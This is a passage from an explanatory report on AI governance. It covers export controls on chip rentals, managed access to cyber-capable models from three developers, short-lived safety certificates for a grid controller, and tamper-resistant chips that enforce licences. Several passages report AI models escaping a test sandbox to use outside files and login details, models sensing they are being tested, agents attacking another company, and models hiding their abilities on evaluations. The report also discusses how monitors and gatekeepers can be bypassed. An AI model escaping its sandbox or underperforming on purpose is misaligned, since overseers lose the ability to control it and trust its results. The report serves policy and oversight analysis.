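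The new rule may encourage smuggling. National Law Review suggests that some chips probably reached China illegally in earlier years, but that there was little reason to take that risk while renting chips abroad seemed legal. Now that large rentals need a licence, Chinese companies have a stronger reason to buy smuggled chips. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls. This gives governments a reason to inspect data centres, but smugglers can still use any country where enforcement is weak.

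A buyer can also hide behind a shell company. The US places special export restrictions on a list of foreign companies, and until September 2025 these covered a subsidiary only if it was itself listed. BIS then extended them to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. Less than two months later, after trade negotiations with China, BIS suspended this change until 10 November 2026 (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025).

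The remote-access rule has its own test, based on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. Suppose five Chinese investors each own 20 per cent of a company in Dubai. The customer checks should reveal the investors, but if none controls the company, it may have no Chinese parent and the supplier may not need a licence. The supplier would also have to trace the ownership correctly, using registers in countries that may not publish who owns a company.

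### Chips outside the rule

The new rule appears not to cover a Chinese company that remotely rents chips located in the United States. The licence requirement depends on an export or a transfer abroad, and these chips never leave the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule might have covered some of these customers through its control on model weights, because the trained model would have left the country.

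Once a company owns a cluster, no outside provider monitors how it uses the chips. A buyer with no restricted customers can legally import 50,000 H100s into a country where the export needs no licence, and after the sale the supplier has no reason to ask what the buyer trains. If the buyer later rents the chips to a Chinese company, the buyer will need a licence, but BIS can learn of the change only from the buyer, an informant or an inspection.

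Chinese chips are a more lasting limit on what American suppliers can control. According to the leaked remarks, Huawei could supply DeepSeek with 16,000 chips, only 8 per cent of what DeepSeek's head wanted for a frontier model. But even if each chip had just half the performance of an H100, they would together have more than ten times the computing power that the BIS limit allows. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 37 days. American controls can therefore keep a Chinese developer from matching the largest training runs, but not from reaching that threshold.

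In May 2025, BIS warned that anyone who uses Huawei's AI chips risks breaking US export law, because Huawei probably needed American technology to develop or make them and did not have permission. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) reports that the warning applies to companies inside and outside the United States. The warning may deter a data centre operator in Malaysia that also wants to buy from Nvidia, but a Chinese developer that already can't buy Nvidia's best chips has much less to lose by ignoring it.

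### Objections from privacy, trade and law

Customer checks reveal commercially sensitive information, such as how many chips a company rents and when its training runs begin. Heim and colleagues reply that providers already collect most of this data, and that the checks would affect only customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. The BIS limit of 758 H100s is lower than that, at about $17 million a year, assuming a price of $2.50 per chip per hour. Data centres also have to check customers with no connection to China, because they can't tell which customers have one until they check.

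Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could make it harder for American cloud providers to sell abroad, particularly to governments, and that AI development could move to countries with weaker rules. A data centre that depends on American chips remains subject to US export law even if it moves abroad, so the controls will probably last longer than ordinary cloud regulation would. But every restriction gives other countries a reason to buy chips elsewhere.

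Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS made similar complaints about the AI Diffusion Rule, saying that it burdened companies and damaged relations with countries in its second tier. The replacement affects fewer countries, but the five it singles out have some reason to object too. An American cloud company can import chips into Malaysia without a licence if its supplier files the monthly reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. BIS can reply that American companies are easier for it to investigate and punish.

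The dispute over BIS's legal authority could undo part of the rule. BIS has authority to regulate exports, but its earlier advice exempted rented computing power because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control rentals. Congress has not passed the bill.

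BIS calls the rule a logical extension of its existing controls. It argues that a "transfer" occurs when a chip's owner starts using it for a restricted customer, even if the chip doesn't move. According to National Law Review, BIS claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, because chips sent to another country to serve a Chinese company were already "for" that company. That claim is hard to reconcile with BIS's statement in October 2023 that it was still considering how to respond to the possibility that China would use rented computing to get around the controls.

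BIS probably has a stronger legal case for requiring a licence for new shipments, since it has long controlled exports according to their intended use. Its case is weaker against a foreign operator that imported its chips legally and later rents them to a different customer. WilmerHale also point out that the rule requires existing data centres to obtain a licence within 90 days without identifying which prohibition the licence would exempt them from.

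## Managed access to trained models

Managed access restricts a trained model by giving different users different rights to it. A limit on rented chips, by contrast, does little to stop someone from running a model that already exists. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restricted models that are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They wanted to keep these abilities from attackers, but similar restrictions could also make a safety guarantee easier to obtain, because a verifier has much less to consider if it knows who will use a model, with which tools and for how long.

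### Structured access

Managed access was earlier called "structured access," a name from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). At the time, AI researchers were mostly debating which code and models to publish. Shevlane pointed out that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use, so a developer can let people use it without giving them the file. He compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

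Publishing only part of the information needed to use a model works less well than managed access. Because the chatbot DialoGPT often gave offensive answers, Microsoft researchers released it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found replacement code online could still run the full chatbot, while the rest couldn't use it at all. Recipients can also pass the information on.

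Shevlane divides structured access into two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use a model and for what, through either software or procedures. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could turn away customers who plan to use it that way, without removing medical text from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls.

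Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could access only through the company's servers. Developers can also put controls into software that runs on a customer's machine, but he thought the cloud was much better suited to such controls because the customer has no copy to tamper with.

### The parts and their weaknesses

Managed access usually combines several measures, and each of them can fail in its own way.

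| Part | What the developer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and purpose checks | Establishes who the user is and what they plan to do | An honest-looking customer can lie or change plans |
| Tiers of function | Gives a few users abilities that it withholds from the rest | Software has to recognise which requests are dangerous |
| Limits on tools and volume | Restricts internet access, connected software and the number of requests | A patient user can spread the work over weeks or accounts |
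| Monitoring | Records and reviews requests and answers | May find the harm only afterwards |
| Withdrawal of access | Suspends a user or switches off a function | Cannot undo what the user has already learned or built |
| Protection of the weights | Keeps the model file on guarded machines | One theft defeats every other part |

A staged release differs from managed access because its restriction is temporary. The developer starts with a few users and later admits the rest. A refusal trained into a model applies to everyone, so it blocks a hospital's security team as well as a criminal. Open weights rule out managed access because the developer cannot cut off a user. Companies often combine these approaches, as Google did with its latest model.

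### Three restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company published a 244-page description of the model and gave access to a consortium called Project Glasswing, whose members included Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software got access first so that they could fix their code before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, as Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports.

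Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both on sale by November, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is broadly available, but its classifiers (programs that inspect requests) block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. When they block a request, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos is for users Anthropic has vetted.

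Anthropic also lets companies benefit from Mythos without using it directly. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 would run inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities. Customers presumably have much less freedom to direct the model this way. A dishonest customer might still scan widely used open-source code and not disclose the flaws.

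Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates, and that in August OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of an existing model. Fortune (2026) reports that when GPT-6 Astra followed in September, OpenAI gave a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and operators of critical infrastructure, access to the model's full cybersecurity abilities.

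OpenAI now runs two tiers of access under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on several models but normally leaves Astra's standard safeguards in place. Daybreak Red reduces refusals on Astra too, for work such as authorised attacks on a company's own systems. Administrators must turn on this access for particular people or projects, and paying OpenAI does not guarantee approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue. An earlier version of OpenAI's rules required them to verify their identity and sign up with a physical security key.

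Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September with a smaller cybersecurity model. The program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms, and has more than 650 partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). At the end of the month, Google announced its flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, and made it available first to selected cybersecurity partners, as Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports. Two weeks later it opened Argon to paying customers generally, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. The restricted start was therefore mostly a staged release. Google still manages access to a version without cyber guardrails, which it gives to vetted defenders, according to CNA's *Google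 launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*.

The terms in late 2026 were broadly similar:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less restricted version | Mythos 5.2 | Astra with reduced refusals; GPT-6 Cyber | Argon without cyber guardrails |
| Who can get it | Vetted organisations, and individuals in one tier | Approved businesses; GPT-6 Cyber needs a second approval | Security teams inside vetted organisations |
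| What ordinary customers get | Fable 5.2, with cyber and biology blocks | Astra with standard safeguards | Argon with guardrails |
| Some of the conditions | Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default | No resale; GPT-6 Cyber accepts only approved internet addresses | No resale; phishing-resistant login; partners track employees' use |

Anthropic's tier for individuals, Defense Access, is open to applications from independent researchers and bug hunters, among others. Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

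Vetting may protect less than these lists suggest. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.1, which was available only to vetted users, rediscovered 78.3 per cent of them. Opus 5.5, which ordinary customers can use with safeguards, rediscovered 81.3 per cent when Anthropic switched the safeguards off. An ordinary customer who got around the safeguards could therefore use a model at least as good at this particular task without being vetted.

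### What outsiders can check

In all three programmes the developer chooses its own users, and outsiders can learn little about the choice. Fortune reported that OpenAI declined to name the organisations with full access to Astra, while Google displays the logos of some partners. None of the three companies' programme descriptions mentions an independent body that reviews refusals.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, as did two other outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. But outsiders cannot easily judge the safeguards from Anthropic's published figures. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says that the safeguards are just as robust. The drop could come from a better classifier that blocks fewer harmless requests or a laxer one that lets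 more harmful requests through. To tell which, an outsider would need to see how many harmful requests each version missed.

The US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June over national security risks, then allowed more than 100 American organisations to use Mythos 5, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*. A lawyer at a free-speech organisation complained that nobody knew how the government had picked these organisations. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, accepted the case for safety testing but disliked the idea of officials choosing a company's customers. Moving the decision to a government doesn't make it easier to check unless the government publishes its criteria, and any system of official approval would have to solve this problem.

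### A proposal for biological models

Specialised biological design tools can fall below compute thresholds, so controls on access matter more for them. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes restrictions that depend on each tool's risk. Only users who have shown they are legitimate would get access to tools that raise biosecurity concerns. The proposal draws on interviews with more than 20 experts, according to NTI's *AIxBio*.

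Legitimacy is harder to establish in biology than in cybersecurity, where a company can show that it owns the network it wants to attack. A biologist can't show ownership of a virus, so the check has to depend more on the person's institution, record and stated purpose, which could easily favour famous universities. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* asks for transparent criteria that developers apply consistently, and for easy-to-use online services with oversight. It also addresses developers who might otherwise publish their models' weights.

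A month after the proposal appeared, Yassif, who works on the subject at NTI, wrote that NTI still had to define the risk tiers and build a platform to demonstrate the system. Until the system is in use, a scientist's access depends on each developer's own rules, such as Anthropic's separate verification programme for the life sciences.

### How access conditions help a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the guarantee to a whole system of model, hardware and other software, so it does not have to come from the AI model alone. The verifier can therefore check a gatekeeper, a login system, a monitor and a backup as parts of that system.

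The world model for a chat service without access conditions would have to describe everything that millions of people might do with the service's answers. If the only user is a grid operator and the only outputs are generator settings, the world model needs to describe just the grid. The gatekeeper checks each setting, as in Omohundro's design, so nobody has to verify the neural network that produced it.

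A time limit on a safety certificate helps because conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely. If human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the old safety estimate may no longer hold. They expect powerful AI to create unfamiliar situations itself, so a developer should assume that conditions will change. A certificate that lasts a day requires predicting far less of this change than one that lasts for years, and someone has to re-examine the world model when it expires.

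### One grid for 24 hours at a time

Suppose a developer lets a grid operator use a general-purpose model with 200 billion parameters to choose generator settings. The weights stay on the developer's servers. Every five minutes, the model receives measurements and returns a table of settings, and a gatekeeper checks the table before any settings reach a generator. The model has no internet access, and each permission lasts 24 hours. A conventional controller that engineers have already verified can take over at any time.

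Before each period starts, the verifier has to show that the backup could keep the grid within its limits from any situation that the gatekeeper would allow. This is much easier to show for one day than for a whole year. If the grid has 20 regions, and tomorrow's forecast for each one covers a quarter of its yearly range of demand, the space of possible demands shrinks by a factor of 4²⁰, or about a trillion. The work shrinks by far less, because verifiers don't check points one by one, but their bounds are tighter over narrow ranges.

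The operator also knows which power lines will be out of service for maintenance. If 200 lines are running and no more than two fail unexpectedly at once, the verifier has

1 + 200 + 19,900 = 20,101

combinations of failures to consider. If maintenance produces 300 different arrangements over the year, a yearly certificate would have to cover about six million combinations.

The world model can still be wrong, for example because someone connects a solar farm that it doesn't include. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of such a change each day. Under a yearly certificate with no review, the grid would spend an average of about 268 days a year in conditions the certificate doesn't cover. If engineers review the model every midnight and spot 95 per cent of the changes, the average falls to about four days. This benefit comes entirely from the review, so daily certificates that the system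 renews automatically would be no better than a yearly one.

Monitoring can catch some errors before midnight. Suppose the world model predicts a range for each voltage measurement, the measurement should fall outside that range only once in 1,000 predictions, and the operator switches to the backup after three wrong predictions in a day. If the model is correct, the operator will get a false alarm on about one day in 300. If a change on the grid makes one prediction in 20 wrong, the third wrong prediction will come after about 60 predictions on average, or five hours. That may be soon enough for a gradual change in demand, but a sudden fault can black out a region within seconds, so the world model has to allow for such faults in advance.

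Withdrawing access can be dangerous too. If the permission expired during a storm and the model stopped, the grid could black out. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend switching to a trustworthy backup, which works well here because grids already have conventional controllers. The specification therefore has to include the handover, and the gatekeeper has to keep the grid in a state that the backup can manage. Other uses may have no safe state to return to. A model halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new system might do more harm by stopping than by finishing.

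### Stolen logins and stolen weights

The grid certificate now depends on the access conditions. Let p be the verifier's upper bound on the chance of a breach in a day while the conditions hold, and let q be the chance that they fail, for instance because an attacker bypasses the gatekeeper. The total chance of a breach is then at most p + q. If p is one in a million and q is one in 10,000, the bound is 101 in a million. Almost all of it comes from q, so a better proof would hardly help. Past experience is a poor guide to q because, unlike the voltages on a grid, it also depends on an opponent who looks for weak points.

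According to Particle News, Anthropic said it was investigating reports of unauthorised access to a version of Mythos, a restricted model. Physical security keys make a stolen password useless, and a list of approved internet addresses makes a stolen key less useful. Neither helps if the thief is an employee of an approved company. The developer can still close an account once it notices the misuse, so monitoring and withdrawing access need to work together. Monitoring conflicts with some customers' wish to keep their data private. Anthropic plans to run automated checks on records that stay in the customer's own systems, so it doesn't have to store them.

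Stolen weights are much worse, because none of these checks apply to them. At two bytes per parameter, the 200-billion-parameter model takes up 400 gigabytes. A busy chat service that produces 16 billion tokens a day sends out roughly 64 gigabytes of text, so the weights equal about six days of its ordinary traffic. Over the grid operator's connection, the model sends out only 576 kilobytes a day if each table contains 500 four-byte settings. At that rate, the weights would take about 1,900 years to transfer.

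Narrow access conditions simplify the proof and also protect the weights, provided that no copy can be reached through a wider connection. But the developer will probably serve thousands of other customers from the same weights. An insider who can reach the servers directly could also bypass the customer connections. Hardware that runs a model only with permission might limit what a thief can do with the weights, but ordinary servers run whatever their owner loads.

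### How long a head start lasts

Access controls on one model lose most of their value when anyone can download an equally capable one. Bug's *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu*, a Croatian report from June 2026, reports Anthropic's estimate that many companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. Anthropic warned that some might release them without protection against misuse. By the time of the report, OpenAI had already made GPT-5.5, which has similar abilities, available to a wider group of partners.

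If open models trail the best restricted ones by nine months, managed access can hold back only the abilities developers have added in the last nine months. This delay is still useful if defenders use the time well. The first 50 or so Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by June, according to Bug. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it and users install the fix, so the number of repairs would be a better measure of what the delay achieved.

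One security firm's tests give some evidence of how far ahead a restricted model is. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's account of the unnamed firm, which said that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other frontier model it tested. At least one other model had found each of the rest. If attackers could use all of those models freely, keeping Mythos from them would hide only a sixth of these bugs from them, though some of the other models may also be restricted.

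Defenders who finish their repairs with one generation of models will also have to race attackers to find and fix more bugs when the next arrives. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find, but that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's results. An open model of similar ability would not affect the proof about the grid operator's own controller, but it would give attackers a better tool for breaking into the gatekeeper.

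### Who is left out

Managed access gives a head start only to those included. Before the June expansion, Anthropic had limited access to the United States and Britain. Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere pressed for access or at least for the findings, and European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to negotiate. Bug, citing the Financial Times, lists the countries in the wider group, which were mostly rich allies of the United States, plus India, with none in Africa or Latin America.

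Who gets access to a model matters for security as well as fairness. If a small country's hospitals run the same software as American ones, they benefit when Glasswing partners repair it, but they get much less help with software that only they use. A country that depends on access can also lose it suddenly. In June, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for organisations in the United States first.

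Independent researchers face a similar problem, because OpenAI accepts individuals for Daybreak Blue but not, as a rule, for Red. A researcher without an employer therefore normally can't use Astra with reduced refusals to study how it attacks systems. Vetting is easiest for large organisations with security departments and long records, which already have the most resources. In the commercial programmes of 2026, developers decided who got access. Shevlane argued that managed access need not concentrate power in technology companies, because developers could hand these decisions to others or governments could regulate them.

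### Use inside the developer

Customer checks do not cover agents that a developer runs itself, so they could not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026.

Anthropic tests for this danger by giving its models tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running software. Most of the more than 1,800 tasks could be completed only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the tasks, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent, still more than 50 cases. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

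A developer could apply the grid operator's conditions to its own agents: a stated purpose, a short list of tools, a permission that expires and a monitor that the agents cannot alter. This would be harder than for the grid, because agents that write code or do research need many tools, and a world model of everything they might do with those tools would be very large. The developer would also be checking itself, so someone outside the team that wants the results, and preferably outside the company, would need the power to stop the work.

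## Chips that check permissions and proofs

Ordinary servers don't stop a thief from running stolen weights. Hardware that checked each program for permission before running it could apply the same rules to a developer, a customer and a thief. The required permission could be a proof of safety, which would combine compute governance and formal guarantees in one mechanism.

### Programs that carry a proof

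Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula helped develop in the 1990s, comes with a proof that the recipient's computer checks before running the code, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier. Early proofs covered modest properties, such as a program never confusing one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the idea to advanced AI. An AI system could write both the program and its proof, but not the software that checks the proof.

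The chips that would run only such code are an example of what they call "provably compliant" hardware, meaning hardware that provably meets a formal specification. Further rules would govern how people may change the specification, for instance by setting a voting procedure.

The scheme is practical only because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. A checker goes through the string once, so its work grows roughly in proportion to the length. A blind search may have to try every possible string, and even with only two symbols there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, strings of length 100. If the problem splits into two independent halves of 50 symbols each, the number of candidates falls to 2 × 2⁵⁰, about 2 × 10¹⁵. AI systems search more cleverly, but finding the proof still takes most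 of the computation, and the checker can stay small. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a proof checker of only 300 lines of code.

A chip in the power grid's control room could check the stability certificate before running the controller. If someone retrained the controller, the old proof would no longer match, so the chip would not run the new version. This would partly meet Ammann's demand for evidence that a proof applies to the system in use.

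A chip that required such a proof before running a general-purpose model would never run one. Chips for today's models therefore have to accept weaker evidence, such as a licence or a test result.

### A sealed chip with a second processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design of this kind, called flexHEG. ARIA commissioned the work, and Ammann and Dalrymple are two of its four authors. A sealed enclosure contains an AI chip, its memory and a second, smaller "guarantee processor". In the fullest version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read, encrypt or block it.

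The guarantee processor uses a private key to sign statements about what the chip has done, a process called attestation. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a statement came from that device and hasn't been altered. The signatures are trustworthy only to the extent that the enclosure protects the private key, because anyone who extracted it could sign false statements.

Sensors in the enclosure therefore watch for a break-in. *Part II*, the technical volume of the proposal (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes a conductive mesh in the walls whose electrical resistance changes if someone cuts it. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. If they detect tampering, the device erases its keys. It could also destroy the AI chip, for example by discharging capacitors through its circuits. A simpler enclosure would only leave visible evidence of tampering, which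 may be enough if inspectors visit regularly and nobody needs to stop the misuse at once.

The rules will need to change over time, so the guarantee processor accepts new firmware (its built-in software), but only if enough authorised parties have signed it. Suppose an update needs five signatures out of seven. A thief would have to steal five keys to install malicious firmware, but any three parties could block an urgent security fix by refusing to sign. Who should hold the keys is a political question, and if several states are involved, they would need to agree on the answer.

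### One training run, step by step

Suppose a developer has 10,000 sealed chips, each as fast as an H100, and wants to train the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples. Training takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 35 days with the chips running at 40 per cent of full speed. The chips' rules require a licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, an evaluation of the finished model and approved hardware for running it. The flexHEG reports describe each of these mechanisms, but not this combination.

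The developer sends the licensing body a list of the chips and the connections between them. If the body approves the run, it signs a licence with an expiry date. Each guarantee processor checks the signature, compares the date with its own secure clock and confirms that its firmware is recent enough. The licence can arrive by any route, so the data centre doesn't need an internet connection.

The expiry date gives the licensing body control. A chip's owner decides what information reaches it and could block a command to stop, so Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable way to switch chips off remotely. But a three-month licence, the technical report's example, would outlast the whole 35-day run. To be able to stop the run within a week, the licensing body would have to issue licences of a week or less.

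Next, each guarantee processor creates a random key for its outgoing data and shares it only with the listed chips it needs to reach. An unlisted chip plugged into the network receives data it can't decode. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between H100s would use about 3 per cent of the chips' computing power.

The FLOP count starts at zero, after every chip has restarted to clear its memory. Whenever a chip sends data, its guarantee processor attaches a log of how many operations each chip may have contributed to that data. The receiving processor keeps the highest figure for each chip. Keeping a separate entry for each chip avoids counting work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The true total is 3,000, but with a single running total, chip A would add B's 3,000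 to its own 2,000. The entries are about 28 bytes each and take up only 280 kilobytes for the whole cluster. The count passes 10²⁵ on the 30th day, and the guarantee processors would block the run at that point if it had no licence.

The developer might try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as if it were outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could check samples of large inputs, or that the system could accept them only after a long delay. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month wait before each restart, ten runs totaling 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than two years.

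This kind of count should also catch some distilled models that the legal thresholds miss. If the teacher model was trained and runs on flexHEG chips, the log attached to its answers includes the computation used to train it, so the student's total includes it too. But the log is lost if someone collects the answers through an ordinary website and presents them as human writing. An auditor would then have to recognise them as a model's output.

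When training ends, the chips run the required evaluation. The evaluator supplies the test in encrypted form, so the developer can't train the model on the questions. The evaluator never sees the weights, and both sides learn only the result. The rules could also require tests during training and a halt to the run if the model exceeded a capability limit.

The guarantee processors then combine their logs into a short signed statement, for example that the model with a certain fingerprint took less than 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and passed a certain test. A regulator can check the signature without learning the exact FLOP count or anything about the training data.

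Finally, the weights leave the cluster in encrypted form. If the licensing body has approved 16 chips at the grid operator's control centre, only those chips can decrypt the weights, and their rules allow the model to run only with its gatekeeper. A thief who copied the 400-gigabyte file would still have to break into an approved device to use it. The grid operator also couldn't replace the weights after a check, as a customer with full control of rented machines could. But the chips can't confirm that the gatekeeper's output is the only signal reaching the generators, so an engineer still has to inspect the wiring.

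### How the design moved away from Dalrymple's idea

Dalrymple originally imagined chips that would enforce internationally agreed rules by themselves. The chips would have no software bugs, and nobody could tamper with them. No authority would need to receive information from a chip, or know who owned it or where it was. The rules would also limit future rules, so that no update could turn the chips into a surveillance system.

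In an appendix, Petrie and colleagues conclude that key parts of this idea are probably infeasible, at least for the first versions. A chip can't detect malicious intent, and nobody can yet define the safety of a frontier model precisely enough for a chip to check it, so someone outside has to see at least some information. It would also be unreasonable to assume that a new enclosure and new firmware are flawless before people have used them widely. Inspectors would therefore have to visit the chips, and would need a register of their owners and locations. These requirements remove much of the privacy that made the original idea attractive.

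Limiting future rules is just as difficult. Programmers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "phoning home" in a formal language, then write a permanent layer of firmware to enforce the definitions. Nobody could correct a mistake in that layer. Governments might also decline to restrict the rules they can set later.

The revised design treats automatic enforcement as one option among several. The chips might only produce signed evidence, which the owner shares by choice or because a law requires it. An owner could also make a binding commitment by accepting a rule that they can't remove for a fixed period. Its authors suggest that evidence and commitments, without forced updates, may best preserve the spirit of the original design. This seems a sensible retreat, but it gives up much of the original's promise, because if a chip only reports a violation, someone else has to stop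 it.

### From location to safe behaviour

Hardware can support some claims much better than others. The table runs roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Claim | What the hardware can do | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Location of a chip | Measure how quickly it exchanges messages with a trusted landmark | Keeping the chip's identity key secret |
| Size of a cluster | Share keys only among listed chips | Finding hidden connections to other clusters |
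| Total FLOP | Attach a count to all data | Spotting computation disguised as outside data |
| Identity of a model | Link a fingerprint of the weights to a training record | Telling whether the model is one part of a larger system |
| Evaluation result | Show that an approved test ran on those weights | Detecting a model that underperforms on purpose |
| Safe behaviour | Check a proof, if one exists | Defining safety for general-purpose models |

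Location is the easiest property to verify because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose a landmark server in Singapore sends a message to a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia and receives a signed reply within five milliseconds. The signal can have travelled at most 1,500 kilometres round trip, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. That rules out China, since even Hainan, its southernmost province, is roughly 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but to make it seem closer they would have to extract its key and put it in another device near the server.

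Proving that something did not happen is harder. A developer might claim that 80 per cent of its chips are serving users when all of them are training one model. To show that no large training run took place, the developer would have to account for the full capacity of all its chips, including idle ones. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting, and it works only if the inspectors know about every chip.

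A model's identity also doesn't show whether the model is part of a larger system. A developer could train several models, each below the FLOP limit, and route every question to whichever one handles that subject best. Each chip would correctly report a small model, even though the models together formed a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than one large model of the same total size, so a lower FLOP limit could partly compensate for this workaround.

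A chip can establish that an evaluation took place but not that it was a good one. A developer might deliberately train a model to hide its abilities. The chips' records could in principle show whether this had happened, but Petrie and colleagues consider this very difficult to do while keeping the training method private.

Getting a chip to check that a model behaves safely is a largely unsolved problem, because safety depends on what people do with the results. A model that searches a hospital's software for vulnerabilities performs much the same computation whether its user plans to repair them or exploit them. If a narrow system comes with a safety proof, the chip can check the proof, but not whether the world model it relies on is accurate.

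### Confidential computing, offline licences and fixed sets

Some simpler mechanisms could provide parts of flexHEG sooner. Hardware that supports confidential computing is already on sale. It records and signs a fingerprint of the software at start-up, and keeps data encrypted while in use. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are building on this to produce credible records of how a developer trained a model.

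When Petrie and Aarne described Nvidia's version in April 2025, it was an early-access product that worked within a single server. Nvidia did not claim that the product could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Developers also don't have to use confidential computing. It can show that a developer ran an approved program on some chips, but the developer can also run a different program without leaving a record.

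An offline licence is a signed authorisation that a chip's firmware requires from time to time to keep the chip running. The owner can deliver it without connecting the chip to the internet. With the manufacturer's help, a firmware update might add this requirement to some existing chips. A licence alone reveals nothing about how the owner uses the chip, so licences and signed evidence of compliance work better together. The licensing body could renew a licence only after auditors had received that evidence. If a licence counts hours of use instead of expiring on a set date, the owner could leave chips idle and save up time for a secret run.

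A fixed set lets each chip exchange data at high speed only with a specified group of other chips. A set of 64 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would need more than 12 years to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Fixed sets protect privacy well because nobody has to examine what the chips are doing. But 64 H100s could easily run the finished 200-billion-parameter model, so a fixed set would limit training but do little to prevent the use of stolen weights.

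*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that includes offline licences, fixed sets, FLOP caps and restrictions on where a model can run. The paper acknowledges that some of these mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require new hardware.

### Prototypes and costs

By April 2025, engineers had built a flexHEG prototype that measured an AI chip's power use in fine detail. Power readings are hard to fake without altering the hardware and can help distinguish types of work. Researchers had also used existing confidential computing technology to prototype an evaluation that kept the model secret from the test's owner and the test secret from the model's owner. Neither prototype is close to the sealed cluster in the example.

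Some of the components are more mature. Nvidia's chips already contain 10 to 40 small processors for tasks such as security, and Nvidia appears to have formally verified some of the security software that runs on them. IBM and Private Machines sell sealed devices with the highest rating under a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken the current devices, although researchers did extract a key from an older IBM one. An enclosure for AI chips would have to release much more heat than these devices do, up to 1,200 watts from a single Nvidia B200.

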